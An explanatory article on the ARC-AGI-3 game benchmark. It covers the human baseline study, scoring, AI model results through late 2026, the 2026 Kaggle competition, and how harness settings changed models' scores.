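Claude Opus 4.6 moved from third place to first, although its score rose by only a quarter of a percentage point. The order of models that all score below 1% therefore means very little. The April figures are the better starting point for comparisons with later models, because ARC Prize scored them under the rules it still uses.

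## How models are compared with people

Researchers compared people and programs on unfamiliar video games before ARC-AGI-3 existed. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), Tsividis, Loula and colleagues measured how fast people and several programs learned 90 small games. ARC Prize based its first scoring scheme partly on their method.

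### An early comparison on 90 games

The researchers took 17 games from the General Video Game AI competition, designed ten more in the same style, and made variants by changing the objects, mechanics or win conditions. Each game had four to six levels. They showed every object as a plain block of colour and shuffled the colours for each player, so that players could not guess the rules from how the objects looked.

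Tsividis and colleagues recruited 300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and paid them $3.50 plus a bonus of up to $1. Each person played six games, and 20 people played each game. Players knew which keys they could use and that each game had several levels, but they had to work out the rest. The researchers dropped people's results on any games they had played before.

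Their own program, EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, Planning Agent), receives a list of objects and positions instead of a picture. Its world model is a short description of the game in the same language the researchers used to write the games. EMPA looks for the description that best explains what it has observed. To explore, it plans ways to bring together kinds of objects it has not yet seen touch. To win, it simulates possible moves in its world model.

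They compared EMPA with two deep reinforcement learners, Double DQN and Rainbow, which use neural networks. These programs begin by acting at random and build no explicit world model. The researchers measured learning efficiency as

(levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

In a five-level game, a player who finishes every level in 500 steps scores 1 × 5/500 = 0.01. A player who finishes four levels in 500 steps scores 0.8 × 4/500 = 0.0064. A player who takes 50,000 steps to finish all five levels scores 0.0001.

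EMPA learned more efficiently than people on about two-thirds of the games, and its efficiency was within a factor of ten of theirs on 79 of the 90. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while Double DQN took 250,000 steps to finish two and had not finished the other three after a million.

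EMPA had a large advantage in prior knowledge, because its designers gave it a language that fitted the games. For example, it had a built-in assumption that objects affect each other only by touching. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work in environments that match its assumptions less closely. They also did not intend the deep learners as a serious account of how people learn. After 1,000 actions, the deep learners were still acting at random, while people had usually finished the games.

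In August 2025, ARC Prize said this study had inspired its scoring. ARC Prize plotted the levels each player had finished against the actions taken, then expressed a system's action count on each level relative to the human count. The learning-efficiency formula uses the total steps for a game, whereas ARC Prize scored each level separately.

By then, more than 1,200 people had played over 3,900 games on ARC Prize's website. ARC Prize did not use these results as a baseline because it wanted to measure how people learn a game they have never played, and some people might have played anonymously before logging in. It needed a controlled study instead.

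### ARC Prize's study of human players

*ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize tested 486 people on 414 candidate games and recorded 2,893 attempts. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's separate account of the study, gives 458 participants. The difference may be due to excluded sessions.

The testers were members of the public who came to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. They received $115 to $140 per session and $5 for each game they finished. Chollet wrote on Hacker News that a large fraction of them were unemployed or under-employed. ARC Prize did not select testers for puzzle-solving ability, because it wanted to compare models with ordinary people rather than experts.

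Nobody told the testers that the games came from ARC Prize or were related to AI. They received the same short prompt as the models and could see which actions were available. Each person had one attempt at a game and could restart the current level but not return to earlier ones. After 20 minutes the staff asked them to finish, and after 30 minutes the attempt ended.

The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. Successful attempts had a median of 8.1 minutes and unsuccessful ones 5.9, so most people who failed stopped long before the time limit. Some of them might have finished with more patience. Stuck testers also had a reason to move on, because the session was short and they might earn another $5 on another game.

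ARC Prize reports that ten people tested each game, but 2,893 attempts at 414 games is about seven per game. It counted only sessions of more than 30 actions and less than 30 minutes as attempts, which may explain part of the difference. Some candidate games may also have been withdrawn early.

For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize tested hundreds of people at a time, with two or three months between rounds. For ARC-AGI-3, it held small sessions three days a week so that developers could quickly see where players got stuck. The developers studied how many people finished each level and watched replays.

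### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games in ARC-AGI-3. This means that, for each game, at least two testers working independently finished every level on their first attempt. It does not mean that the average tester scored 100%, or that most testers finished most games.

ARC Prize published results for the 25 public games, and they vary widely.

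| Game | Attempts | Finished every level | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| g50t | 14 | 3 | 21% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |

Across all 25 games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In 15 of the games, more than half of the attempts ended before the last level.

These results also put an upper limit on the average person's score under RHAE, because a player's game score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels finished. In ft09, four of the ten testers finished all six levels, and the others finished three, two, two, one, none and none. The highest possible scores are 100% for the first four and 29%, 14%, 14%, 5%, 0% and 0% for the others, an average of 46%. The same calculation for the five public games with exactly ten attempts gives an average of at most 67%, before any deduction for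 wasted actions. The private games are harder for people, so the average there is probably lower.

momom2 calls the contrast between humans at 100% and AI below 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its criteria to get the result it wanted. The criticism is partly fair. The human figure is 100% by construction, because ARC Prize excludes any game that fewer than two people finish. As evidence that the games are possible for people without training, however, two independent successes are enough.

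Two successes in ten are weak evidence that a game is easy. If only one person in ten could finish a game, at least two of ten randomly chosen testers would finish it about 26% of the time. There were hundreds of candidate games, and revised games got further chances, so some games that most people cannot finish probably passed.

ARC Prize has been criticised less for its earlier test, ARC-AGI-2, for which it published an average human score. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that ARC Prize's website listed this average as 60%, though it was unclear which tasks the figure covered. An average for the private games of ARC-AGI-3 would be useful now, because GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% under the Standard harness could be above or below what the average tester would score on the same games. An average would have mattered little at launch, when the best model scored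 0.5%, since even a human average of 30% would have been 60 times that.

A score of 100% is a much stronger claim for an AI system than for people. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% in November 2026. To reach that score, a system must finish every level of every game and, on balance, match the human action counts. No single tester had to do this, because different pairs of people could finish different games.

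### Whose actions set the baseline

The action baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. In the game g50t, ten of the 14 players finished the second level, six finished the third, four finished the fifth and three finished the seventh and last. The baseline for the last level is therefore the median of only three results. On later levels, models are compared with a small group of stronger players.

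*VISTA* (2026), a paper about another harness, explains that AI GameStore, the test built from popular app-store games, uses the median score of everyone who played a game. That method includes people who did badly, but it would not work for action counts, because a person who never finishes a level has no count. ARC Prize replaced the second-best result with the median to limit the effect of luck and unusually good players.

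*ARC-AGI-3* gives two other reference points. One is an estimate of the fewest actions needed by a player who already knows the rules and the goal. The other is the lowest count by any tester on a first run, taken separately for each level. Suppose these are 10 and 14 actions for a level with a baseline of 20. Even the best tester then spent about four actions learning, and a model that used 14 would have matched that tester rather than a typical one. RHAE would reflect little of this difference, since a level's score stops rising once the system is 15% more efficient than the baseline.

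### Advantages on each side

ARC Prize selected games that people could solve, without requiring that any model could solve them. A low AI score therefore shows that some games are manageable for people and hard for AI, but not that people learn every unfamiliar game better. ARC Prize accepts this limit because its tests are meant to find what people can still learn more efficiently than AI. A high AI score is more convincing because the selection favoured people.

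ARC Prize also removed sessions in which testers rushed through many games with little effort, often abandoning the harder ones. It believes these testers had misunderstood the $5 bonus. Removing these sessions raises the share of people who finish but probably has little effect on the action baseline, which counts only finishers. A model's run, however, still counts if the model gives up or repeats a useless action.

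People also bring years of experience with games, an advantage that ARC Prize's ban on words and familiar pictures limits but cannot remove. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked 64 people to think aloud while playing the 25 public games. In 37 of the 144 completed games they analysed (26%), players compared something in the game to something they knew from outside it. One player thought an object in bp35 was a teleport pipe like those in Super Mario, but gave up the idea after trying it.

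Models also drew analogies with things outside the game. Liu and colleagues found such analogies in 22% of the 119 successful games they examined, which models had played in elaborate harnesses. One model recognised a similarity to peg solitaire and another to Lights Out, a puzzle about switching off lights. Models identified between 7% and 11% of rules before seeing them in action, depending on the system, compared with 4% for people. The games were public, so contamination may account for part of the difference. People also don't say everything they notice, and the study left out games that people failed to finish. Still, the results make it hard to argue that only people benefit from knowing other games.

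ARC Prize can be fairly sure that its testers had never seen the games, because they played in person before the games were released and were allowed one attempt. It has less control over what a model has seen. The private games are secret, but developers have known the format since the 2025 preview.

Testers and models also face different limits. A tester has 30 minutes and may take any number of actions. A model has no such time limit, but it may take at most five times the baseline number of actions on a level. A model could therefore plan for an hour without losing points, while a tester would run out of time.

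Testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. The Standard harness gives models no code tools either, but it lets them keep notes, which partly substitute for human memory. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a commercial model could be using tools on its provider's side that ARC Prize cannot see. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code in a separate harness called PRO-LONG, the model wrote route-finders and programs to check its predictions. ARC Prize treats those results as the performance of the model and its tools together, not as a direct comparison with people.

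### Actions, money and time

ARC Prize considered several resources that a learner might use, including data, time, computing power and risk, and chose the number of actions to represent them all. It reasons that a player who needs fewer actions learns from less data and faces fewer hazards. Testers can also count actions in the same way for people and machines. But a model can spend more time and computing power on each action, so a low count does not mean it used little of either.

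The strongest models use fewer actions than people. With the Provider Adapter harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. A study by Liu and colleagues suggests that models save actions both in learning the rules and in using them. On average, people recognised a rule 91 actions after it first took effect, compared with 24 for models in elaborate harnesses. After understanding all the main rules, people needed another 95 actions to finish a level, and the models needed 49. However, the researchers had asked people to describe their thoughts in detail rather than play quickly, which may have led them to use more actions.

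People cost less per game than Astra. ARC Prize calculates that a tester cost about $12.78 per attempted game, by dividing a $115 fee by the nine games people tried in an average session. The table compares this with Astra's runs on the 55 semi-private games, where the cost per game is the total cost divided by 55.

| Player and setup | Score | Total cost | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, Standard harness, maximum reasoning | 62.7% | $26,098 | $475 |
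| Astra, Standard harness, reasoning set to "none" | 35.2% | $49,791 | $905 |
| Astra, Provider Adapter harness, high reasoning | 99.9% | $18,817 | $342 |
| Human tester, fee only | not published | not published | $12.78 |

Astra's best run cost about 27 times as much per attempted game as a human tester. The gap is smaller per finished game, because Astra finished nearly every game and people often did not. If a tester finishes four of nine games, the fee and bonuses come to $135, or about $34 per finished game, which is a tenth of Astra's cost. With the Standard harness, the run with reasoning set to "none" cost nearly twice as much as the one with maximum reasoning, probably because a model that plans badly needs more turns and each turn is a paid request.

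Models can also cost less than people. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at $1.90 a task, while people received $5 a task plus an attendance fee. Those tasks required one answer instead of a long series of actions, and model prices may change again.

ARC Prize also estimates the cost of powering the tester's brain. At 20 watts for 90 minutes and $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, a session uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours and costs 0.6 cents, or about 0.067 cents per game. ARC Prize considers this more comparable to the cost of running a model than the tester's fee is. But a model's price also covers chips, buildings, staff and perhaps profit, so it would be fairer to compare the brain's energy cost with the cost of the electricity the model's chips used. These figures also leave out the cost of training the model and of raising and educating the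 person.

Time is harder to compare because few researchers publish how long their models take. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a run by SARBLOH, a model in a specially built harness, that finished 143 of the 183 levels in the public games in 8.2 hours. On the levels it finished, its median action count was 77% of the human baseline. ARC Prize's testers averaged just under nine minutes per attempt, so one person would take about 3.7 hours to attempt 25 games. The system typically used fewer actions than people on the levels it finished but, by this rough measure, took over twice as long overall.

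The 8.2 hours depend on the hardware, the harness and how many games the system played at once, as well as the model's speed. ARC Prize found that Astra's runs took less than a third as long with the Provider Adapter harness as with the Standard harness.

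## Scores and play records on ARC-AGI-3 since 2025

ARC Prize has changed the games, the formula and the testing software of ARC-AGI-3 since it previewed the test in 2025, so scores from different periods are not always comparable. The table groups the main results by game set and setup.

| Date | System | Game set | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | StochasticGoose | 3 hidden preview games | Team's own program | 12.58% |
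| August 2025 | Blind Squirrel | 3 hidden preview games | Team's own program | 6.71% |
| March 2026, rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 55 semi-private games | Standard harness | 0.50% |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 55 semi-private games | Standard harness | 0.43% |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 55 semi-private games | Standard harness | 0.18% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 55 semi-private games | Standard harness | 1.5% |
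| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55 semi-private games | Standard harness | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 55 semi-private games | Standard harness | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 55 semi-private games | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 55 semi-private games | Standard harness | 49.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 55 semi-private games | Standard harness | 81.2% |
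| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 55 semi-private games | Standard harness | 70.3% |
| December 2026 | Tufa Labs' competition entry | 55 fully private games | Team's own system, offline, limited compute | 72.56% |

In the news article *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reported the Standard scores for October and November and the competition result. He does not say which set of games the three commercial models played, but ARC Prize normally tests such models on the semi-private games.

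ARC Prize's results page lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per release and does not name the harness. It gives Claude Fable 5.2 97.72% and Gemini 4 Argon 97.46%, which matches the 97.5% that Faisal reports for Argon with the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps a model's hidden reasoning between turns. The page therefore seems to mix Provider Adapter scores for recent models with Standard scores for older ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. Many reports compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% under the Standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison.

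### Search programs in the 2025 preview

The preview contest ran from 18 July to 19 August 2025, and teams competed to finish the most levels in three hidden games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*. ARC Prize received 12 entries, tested eight on the hidden games and published results for seven.

| Entry | Method | Levels finished | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
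| StochasticGoose | Guided random search | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Guided random search | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Guided random search | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Guided random search | 11 | 39,881 | 2.24% |
| Fluxonian | Language model with a purpose-built notation | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
| Play Zero Agent | Random play and a language model | 5 | 7,226 | 4.37% |
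| Tomas Engine | Language model; crashed often | 1 | 79 | 3.70% |

The four search programs finished the most levels, and StochasticGoose finished two of the three games. Tomas Engine finished only one level, in 79 actions, but scored slightly higher than Explore It Till You Solve It, which finished 12 levels in 278,158 actions.

StochasticGoose starts by acting almost at random, and its neural network learns from the results which actions change the screen. The network doesn't learn how to win, so the program still reaches the goal by chance, but it wastes fewer tries on keys and cells that do nothing.

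When Blind Squirrel wins a level, it works backwards through its map of visited screens and labels each one with its distance from the win. It then trains a small image-recognition network on these labels to rank actions by how likely they are to lead to the next success. This gives it some measure of progress, but only after it has won a level.

Suppose a level has five working buttons among the screen's 4,096 cells, 300 possible states, and a solution that takes eight clicks in the right order. Learning which cells are buttons removes most of the useless clicks, but there are still 5⁸, or 390,625, sequences of eight clicks. A program that maps the states only has to try five buttons in each of 300 states, or 1,500 clicks at most, plus the clicks needed to return to states it has not finished exploring. A person who notices that the buttons raise and lower blocks towards a line might need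 15 clicks.

If a level's baseline is 15 clicks and a program takes 1,500, the program scores 1% on that level under the plain ratio ARC Prize used in 2025 and 0.01% under the squared ratio it uses now. The current rules would also stop the program after 75 clicks. Tim Scarfe, who interviewed the Tufa Labs team about StochasticGoose, reports that StochasticGoose's approach collapsed once ARC Prize added scoring for action efficiency.

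The drop from 12.58% in the 2025 preview to 0.50% at launch does not mean AI systems got worse. The preview had easier games and a more generous scoring formula, it did not stop slow systems, and entrants could write programs specifically for this type of game.

### The rise under the Standard harness

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored no better than the best launch model. Claude Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5% for about $10,000, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The record rose to 7.8% on 9 July, 30.16% on 24 July and 62.7% in early September. In July, Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that the trend line, if extended, would reach saturation by the end of the year. Astra reached saturation in September with the Provider Adapter harness, but the best score under the Standard harness was still 81.2% in November.

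The formula makes progress look faster than it is. In a seven-level game, a model that plays as efficiently as people scores 3.6% for finishing one level, 10.7% for two, 21.4% for three, 35.7% for four and 53.6% for five. A model that improved by one level with each release would appear to speed up. But the formula does not explain all of the rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Opus 4.8's 1.5% is equivalent to less than half of the first level per game, and Opus 5's 30.16%, less than eight weeks later, is equivalent to nearly four levels.

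Around the time of the Opus 4.8 result, ARC Prize also made small changes to the standard instructions. The new version invites the model to carry notes forward alongside its action, and makes clear that the program will carry out the last action the model mentions. These changes could help a model that had been losing its notes or naming several actions in one reply. Rerunning one of the launch models with the new instructions would show how much they affect scores, but they are unlikely to account for a rise from 1.5% to 62.7%.

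Opus 4.8 also exceeded ARC Prize's limit of $10,000 for a test, and ARC Prize announced a maximum cost per game for later tests. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states that if a model does not produce a complete set of outputs, the remaining tasks count as failures. A strict limit would therefore lower the scores of expensive models. ARC Prize has evidently relaxed the limit, because each of Astra's six runs with the Standard harness cost between $26,098 and $49,791.

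Those six runs used different reasoning settings. According to ARC Prize, Astra scored 62.7% at the maximum setting, 59.3% at the next one down, 54.8% at "high", 38.6% at "medium" and 17.5% at "low". With reasoning set to "none" it scored 35.2%, twice its score at "low", and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. ARC Prize had little time with Claude Opus 5 and tested it on ARC-AGI-3 only at "high", according to its *Claude Opus 5* (2026). At that setting Astra scored 54.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, a smaller gap than the headline scores suggest, although companies define their settings differently.

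The number of games limits how precise the scores can be. If a model scored either 0% or 100% on each of the 55 games, an overall score of 62.7% would have a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, treating the games as a sample of those ARC Prize could have made. The actual standard error is probably somewhat lower, because many games have scores in between. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead of 7.6 points over its predecessor is not much larger than this error. Both models presumably played the same games, which makes the comparison more reliable, but outsiders would need the scores for each game to calculate by how much. The rise from below 1% to above 60% is far too large to be due to the choice of games.

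ARC Prize's results page also shows that models can do well on static puzzles but poorly on games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2, which asks for one answer per puzzle, and 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3, where models have to work out each game's rules and goal for themselves. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. The page does not name the harness, so part of the gap between Sonnet and the other two may come from differences in setup.

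The Decoder reports, citing ARC Prize, that Anthropic's Fable models scored around 20% before Opus 5 appeared, but the results page lists no ARC-AGI-3 score for Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5.

### The 2026 competition

The ARC Prize 2026 competition took place on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Entries ran without internet access and within a fixed limit on computing power, so teams could not use commercial models such as Astra or Claude and had to use models that anyone can download or train their own. Teams could write any software they liked around the model, unlike in the tests with the Standard harness.

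ARC Prize awarded a first milestone prize of $37,500 for the best open-source entries up to 30 June. Tufa Labs, the group behind StochasticGoose, won with a system called The Duck. It runs Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and stores each parameter as an 8-bit number, so the model takes up about 27 gigabytes of memory. According to ARC Prize (2026), The Duck plays in this way:

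1. The software turns the state of the game into variables in a live Python session, which runs each piece of code as soon as the model writes it.
2. The model looks at the board as a picture, as a grid of text characters, or through a tool that zooms in on one region, and chooses whichever suits the moment.
3. It reasons, writes and runs code, takes an action, examines the result and starts again.
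4. When the record of play gets too long, the software deletes the oldest messages and keeps only the instructions and the recent history.

The fourth step lets the model play indefinitely, but anything it learned early in a game disappears unless it is still in the recent history or in a Python variable.

Reki came second, and forge, by Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, came third. Both use Gemma 4 31B to choose actions directly from pictures of the board, without writing code. Reki's model describes what has changed, makes a short plan and names its next one to four actions. It also updates a written memory about every ten steps. A separate set of rules steers exploratory clicks towards small shapes in rare colours that look like buttons. If clicking one type of object never changes anything, the rules avoid that type for the rest of the level. These rules, written in advance, resemble what StochasticGoose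 learned through thousands of tries.

Adding more software did not reliably help. Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools hurt its model and that letting the model improvise worked better. The team attributes its gains to using images and stronger base models. Forge can generate several candidate actions and have a second component choose among them, but its best run had these features switched off. Murad found that results on the public games did not predict results on the hidden ones well, which fits ARC Prize's decision to make the two sets different. These are the teams' own observations, and neither team published an experiment comparing its system with and without each tool on the private games.

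ARC Prize announced the final results on 4 December 2026. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. Fields Model, the entry of researcher Yi-Chia Chen, came second, 1.4 percentage points behind, and an NVIDIA team finished almost 12 points further back. Faisal reports that the winning solutions are open source and that the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

Tufa Labs' 72.56% is higher than Astra's 62.7%, but this does not show that its model is better, because the two were tested under different conditions. The competition uses the fully private games, and ARC Prize tested Astra on the semi-private ones. Tufa Labs could also design its software for this format and improve it over several months, while Astra had only five sentences of instructions and its own notes. Tufa Labs' result does show that a system can learn most of these hidden games with modest computing power and no commercial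 model. In June 2025 no such system existed, and the best model at the benchmark's launch in March 2026 scored 0.50%.

### How earlier models misread the games

Scores cannot show why a model failed, so ARC Prize studied how GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 played the public games. Its staff wrote a correct strategy for each game and had AI coding tools compare it step by step with the models' reasoning. A person then checked the findings. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the official test, so ARC Prize ran it again in a mode that asks for fuller explanations. The analysis of GPT-5.5 therefore covers different runs from those that produced its 0.43% score.

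The game cd82 illustrates the most common failure, in which a model identifies what an action does but not what it is for. The player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a pattern at the top left of the screen. Opus 4.7 had identified the key that rotated the container by its fourth step and found another that poured paint by its sixth, but it never combined the two and scored 0%. In late July, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first of the game's six levels, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

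The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated the symbol-matching game ls20 as a version of Breakout, an arcade game about knocking out bricks with a ball. In other runs, models brought up Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. They based a theory of the whole game on a visual resemblance, then used their actions to test it. Using an analogy is fine if the player drops it when it fails, as the person in the study by Liu and colleagues did with the supposed teleport pipe.

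The third failure was winning a level without understanding it. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleports the character. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus 4.7 kept its mistaken belief, decided that it had to click each target to fill it, and never recovered. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, it understood the first level correctly. At step 227 it discovered the second level's new rule, that the player can move the mirror's axis, but it then began inventing rules about punching holes.

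The two models failed differently. Opus 4.7 quickly settled on a theory and acted on it, even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas and was more likely to mention the right one, but it did not commit to it. In ar25, it named the mirror effect and then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. The scores of 0.18% for Opus 4.7 and 0.43% for GPT-5.5 do not show this difference. To improve, Opus 4.7 needed to test its theories harder, while GPT-5.5 needed to choose one.

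ARC Prize's notes on later models describe progress on the first of these problems. It found that Opus 4.8 treated the games as systems of objects, whereas Opus 4.7 had treated them as pictures, and that Opus 4.8 succeeded on some early levels. Claude Opus 5 finished five public games that no model had finished before, four of them with human-level efficiency or better. This brought the number of public games finished by any model to six of 25. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 also translated games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections, which ARC Prize had not seen a model do before.

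An equation helps because it lets a player calculate a move instead of finding it by trial and error. If a mirror stands at column *m*, an object at column *x* has its reflection at column 2*m* − *x*. With a mirror at column 20, a player who needs the reflection at column 30 can work out that the object must move to column 10. A player who knows only that "the two shapes move in opposite directions" has to move the object and check where the reflection lands.

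### How Astra played

With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, so it matters how much information they hold. ARC Prize's review of GPT-6 Astra found that the model invented a compact notation for each game. In the game s5i5, where the player changes the length of coloured mechanisms, one note read `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, a three-step plan for the mechanisms with colours 8 and 10. Another, `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)`, lists where to click to shorten one mechanism, rotate the arrangement and lengthen another. In the game wa30, Astra wrote `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west`, which gives the turn, the player's position, what they are carrying and the direction they face.

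Together, notes like these give the current state, the controls and a plan, which is most of what a player needs. They are much better evidence of a world model than a score because anyone can compare them with the game. Ying and colleagues left open whether a large system might adapt to new games without any structured account of them. In these games at least, Astra wrote such an account. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models but found Astra's more precise and denser. However, ARC Prize chose the examples itself and did not test whether the notation caused the high score. An experiment could test this by requiring Astra to write its notes in ordinary sentences of the same total length.

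In PRO-LONG, the harness that lets it run code, Astra wrote programs to play tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols. It began by finding routes and wrote a program to solve the maze. It then added a program for the rules of combat and another that modelled the patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. Astra extended its world model as the game introduced new mechanics and checked the model against observations, which Opus 4.7 had failed to do in ka59.

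With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum reasoning, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the human baseline. On a level with a baseline of 40 actions, that would be about 19 actions, although 34 would be enough for the highest possible score. The average does not show whether Astra learned the rules faster or made fewer mistakes afterwards. Comparing Astra's action counts with ARC Prize's estimates for a player who already knows each game would help to separate the two.

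ARC Prize describes the play of frontier models as "a more binary-like pattern", in which a model either fails to understand a game or understands it and then plays about as efficiently as a person. This fits Astra's results well, but the test contributes to the pattern by cutting models off at five times the baseline. A model that would have understood a level after six or seven times the baseline therefore counts as a failure. But the cut-off cannot explain why Astra's successes cluster around half the human count, because it would also have allowed wins at two or three times the baseline.

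A model's understanding can also vary with its reasoning setting. With the Standard harness, Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% depending only on that setting. A model can even win a level efficiently with the wrong idea of the rules, as Opus 4.7 did on the first level of ka59. Finishing a level in few actions is therefore good evidence that a model understood the game only if it also finishes the harder levels, where a lucky misunderstanding is more likely to fail.

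## Experiments that change the software around the model

Changing the reasoning setting alone raised Astra's score on the semi-private games from 17.5% to 62.7%, and changing the harness can move a score even further. Researchers measure this effect by running one model on the same games in two or more harnesses. The gaps they have found matter when interpreting any published score. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, has scored 13.3%, 38.3% and almost 99% on the same 25 public games.

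### What GPT-5.6 Sol lost between turns

GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% in July 2026 puzzled staff at OpenAI, because the model had already finished Pokémon FireRed and, according to the company, solved long-standing problems in mathematics. They read records of its play and saw that it thought for a long time before each action but made little progress. They traced much of this to two features of ARC Prize's harness.

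OpenAI's models write private reasoning before they reply, and the harness discarded that reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written with them, but not the plans and ideas behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold at most 42 frames. On a level that takes 100 actions, the model would no longer be able to see its first moves before the halfway point.

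OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two settings that it offers developers through its API and also uses in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. One setting, retained reasoning, passes the model's earlier private reasoning to the next turn. The other, compaction, summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text, including its reasoning. It also finished all six levels of cd82, the paint-dipping game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. OpenAI published a result only for the two settings together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

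The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3%, which was scored on the public games, with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the harder semi-private games. In ARC Prize's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the same proportion held with the two settings on, 38.3% on the public games would correspond to about 22% on the semi-private ones, which is below Opus 5's score. This is only a rough estimate, but it shows that the experiment is much better evidence about harnesses than about which model is stronger. OpenAI also estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, which is higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3%.

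ARC Prize first replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison between models fair. Chollet then ruled out harnesses that are built for the test or contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general-purpose settings that any customer of a provider's API can turn on. He admitted that using different settings for different providers creates a parity problem, but considers this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. The Decoder reads this as a concession that the official test had put GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage. It also asks whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface without features that Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, the official scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 were less comparable than they looked.

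OpenAI's finding may also explain a result in ARC Prize's earlier study of GPT-5.5. In the game ar25, GPT-5.5 named the correct rule and then considered several others, which ARC Prize treated as a weakness of the model. A model that loses its reasoning after every move might well behave like this. OpenAI ran its experiment on GPT-5.6 Sol, not GPT-5.5, so this explanation is plausible but untested. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model had the opposite problem and held on to a wrong theory.

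### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in the Standard harness and in the Provider Adapter harness, which has both features OpenAI had recommended.

| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
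| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

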